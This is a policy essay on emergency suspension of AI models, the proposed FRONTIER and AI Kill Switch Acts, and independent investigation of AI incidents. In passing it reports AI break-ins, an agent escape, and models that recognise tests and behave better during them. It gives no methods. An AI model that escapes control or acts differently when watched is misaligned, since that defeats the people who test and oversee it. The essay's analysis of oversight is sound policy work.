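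Vague conditions also let officials ask for things that have little to do with the danger. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its testers and computing power for its research. These may all be useful, but a company whose best products are switched off can't easily refuse. An anonymous lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* feared that developers would stop cooperating voluntarily with official tests. Anthropic instead agreed to cooperate more, although the suspension makes it hard to call that voluntary.

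Anthropic is drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Such a scale could make suspensions and restorations more consistent. But companies should not set the thresholds alone, because they lose money whenever a score is high enough to require a suspension.

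### Time limits in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which handles the ending of emergency orders much better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. The commerce secretary could suspend a model, including its use inside the company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding, and would have to lift any order as soon as the model met the criteria or the risk passed.

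The June order might have failed this bill's test for catastrophic risk, which requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Where the danger is help with a cyberweapon, the help must also not be "otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic's evidence about other models would have been directly relevant to that condition. The time limits would have made no difference, because the June order ended well before the 45th day. The duty to lift an order early therefore matters more than the expiry date. Congress could strengthen that duty by letting a company apply to have the order lifted as soon as it thinks it has met the criteria, and requiring an answer within three days.

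According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry, the bill was still before a House committee in September. Automatic expiry also has a danger of its own, since a distracted official could let an unsafe model return by missing a deadline. Governments can reduce that risk by writing conditions like these into the order:

| Condition for return | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer understands the cause | It can reproduce the failure from saved records |
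| The repair works | The failure does not recur in many realistic runs |
| No copies are running elsewhere | Cloud operators have searched and found none |
| The return is reversible | Staff have tested the off switch and kept an earlier version ready |

It takes many clean runs to show that a repair has reduced a rare failure. If a model completes n runs without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. Anthropic searched its records and found roughly one break-in per 47,000 runs, so it would need about 141,000 clean runs to show that a repaired model fails less often. An automated test system can do that many, but the runs have to resemble real work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

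The model could then return in stages, as Mythos did when the government first cleared it for just over 100 American companies and agencies. Each stage should last long enough for problems to show. England left five weeks between its steps out of lockdown, but a few days may be enough for AI.

### Who would investigate an AI incident

Restoring a model safely depends on knowing why it failed, and the developer now usually investigates that alone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the AI Incident Database lists roughly 1,600 incidents. As far as its author could tell, nobody with the power to demand answers had investigated any of them. METR and Redwood Research examined the break-in at Hugging Face, but private groups cannot compel a company to hand over records.

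The US National Transportation Safety Board is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator too. An AI investigator would need the same freedom to criticise public bodies, since Britain's AI Security Institute has had an incident in its own tests.

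The United States tried something similar for cybersecurity. It created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and the board's 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft identified failures. But the board was based on an executive order and had no power to compel evidence. The government dissolved it in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

| Proposal | Who would investigate | Main weakness |
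|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, with power to compel evidence | It would be judging its own shutdown orders |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed private organisation that the developer hires | Covers only the very largest developers |
| Ortega's regime | One government agency, with access to the model | Covers only publicly released models |

*Congress moves at tech pace* is slightly too harsh in saying that the FRONTIER Act creates a reporting desk with "no detectives". After a serious incident, a new official in the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers and read the full results. But the assessors would depend on the industry for their income, and the commentary estimates that only about five companies would be covered.

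Ortega would let the agency that investigated an incident require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness, without waiting for Congress. Aviation investigators don't have that power. But employees may speak less freely to an investigator who can impose expensive changes. One compromise is to keep the investigator separate from the regulator and make the regulator answer each recommendation by a deadline. American law already gives the transportation secretary 90 days to answer the NTSB, and an AI regulator could have two weeks.

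Interest in Washington grew after the break-ins. At an August event that LawAI (2026) co-hosted, its managing director for American policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents. This goes well beyond the voluntary reporting hub that Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan commission like the one on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and for independent reviewers inside AI companies straight away. The reviewers seem more urgent, because the commission on the 2001 attacks took about 20 months to report.

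In November, DiMolfetta (2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*) reported on a bill to create a review board covering both cybersecurity and AI. The same week, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus that plans to have developers and experts brief lawmakers soon after an incident (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus*). Briefings can be arranged quickly, but lawmakers would hear mainly what the developer chose to tell them.

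### Trade secrets, security and blame

Companies will object that investigators could expose their trade secrets. An investigation board could copy the FRONTIER Act's workable rule for assessments, which lets the developer remove trade secrets from the public version but requires it to describe what it removed and why. Officials who see the full text can challenge the removals. Aircraft makers accept closer contact than this, with their engineers working alongside NTSB investigators.

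Security is a more serious objection. A report that explains how an agent escaped could help another agent escape, and a board that held copies of several companies' models would attract spies. Investigators could examine each model on the developer's own computers so that the board would not need copies. As with incident reports, they should withhold the escape method until other developers have fixed the weakness.

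Investigators of an AI incident can restart the same model from the same point hundreds of times and change one instruction at a time, whereas air-accident investigators cannot repeat a crash. They can do this only if the developer has kept the exact model and its records. The AI Kill Switch Act before the US House of Representatives would require developers to keep these only after a shutdown order. That may be too late if a company deletes its logs every month, so the duty should begin when staff first discover an incident.

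Employees may also hide mistakes if they expect an investigation to end in blame. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though the underlying facts can still be used in court. The same rule would suit AI, because victims could still use the records to sue, and engineers could explain their errors to investigators without the investigators' conclusions becoming evidence for the plaintiff.
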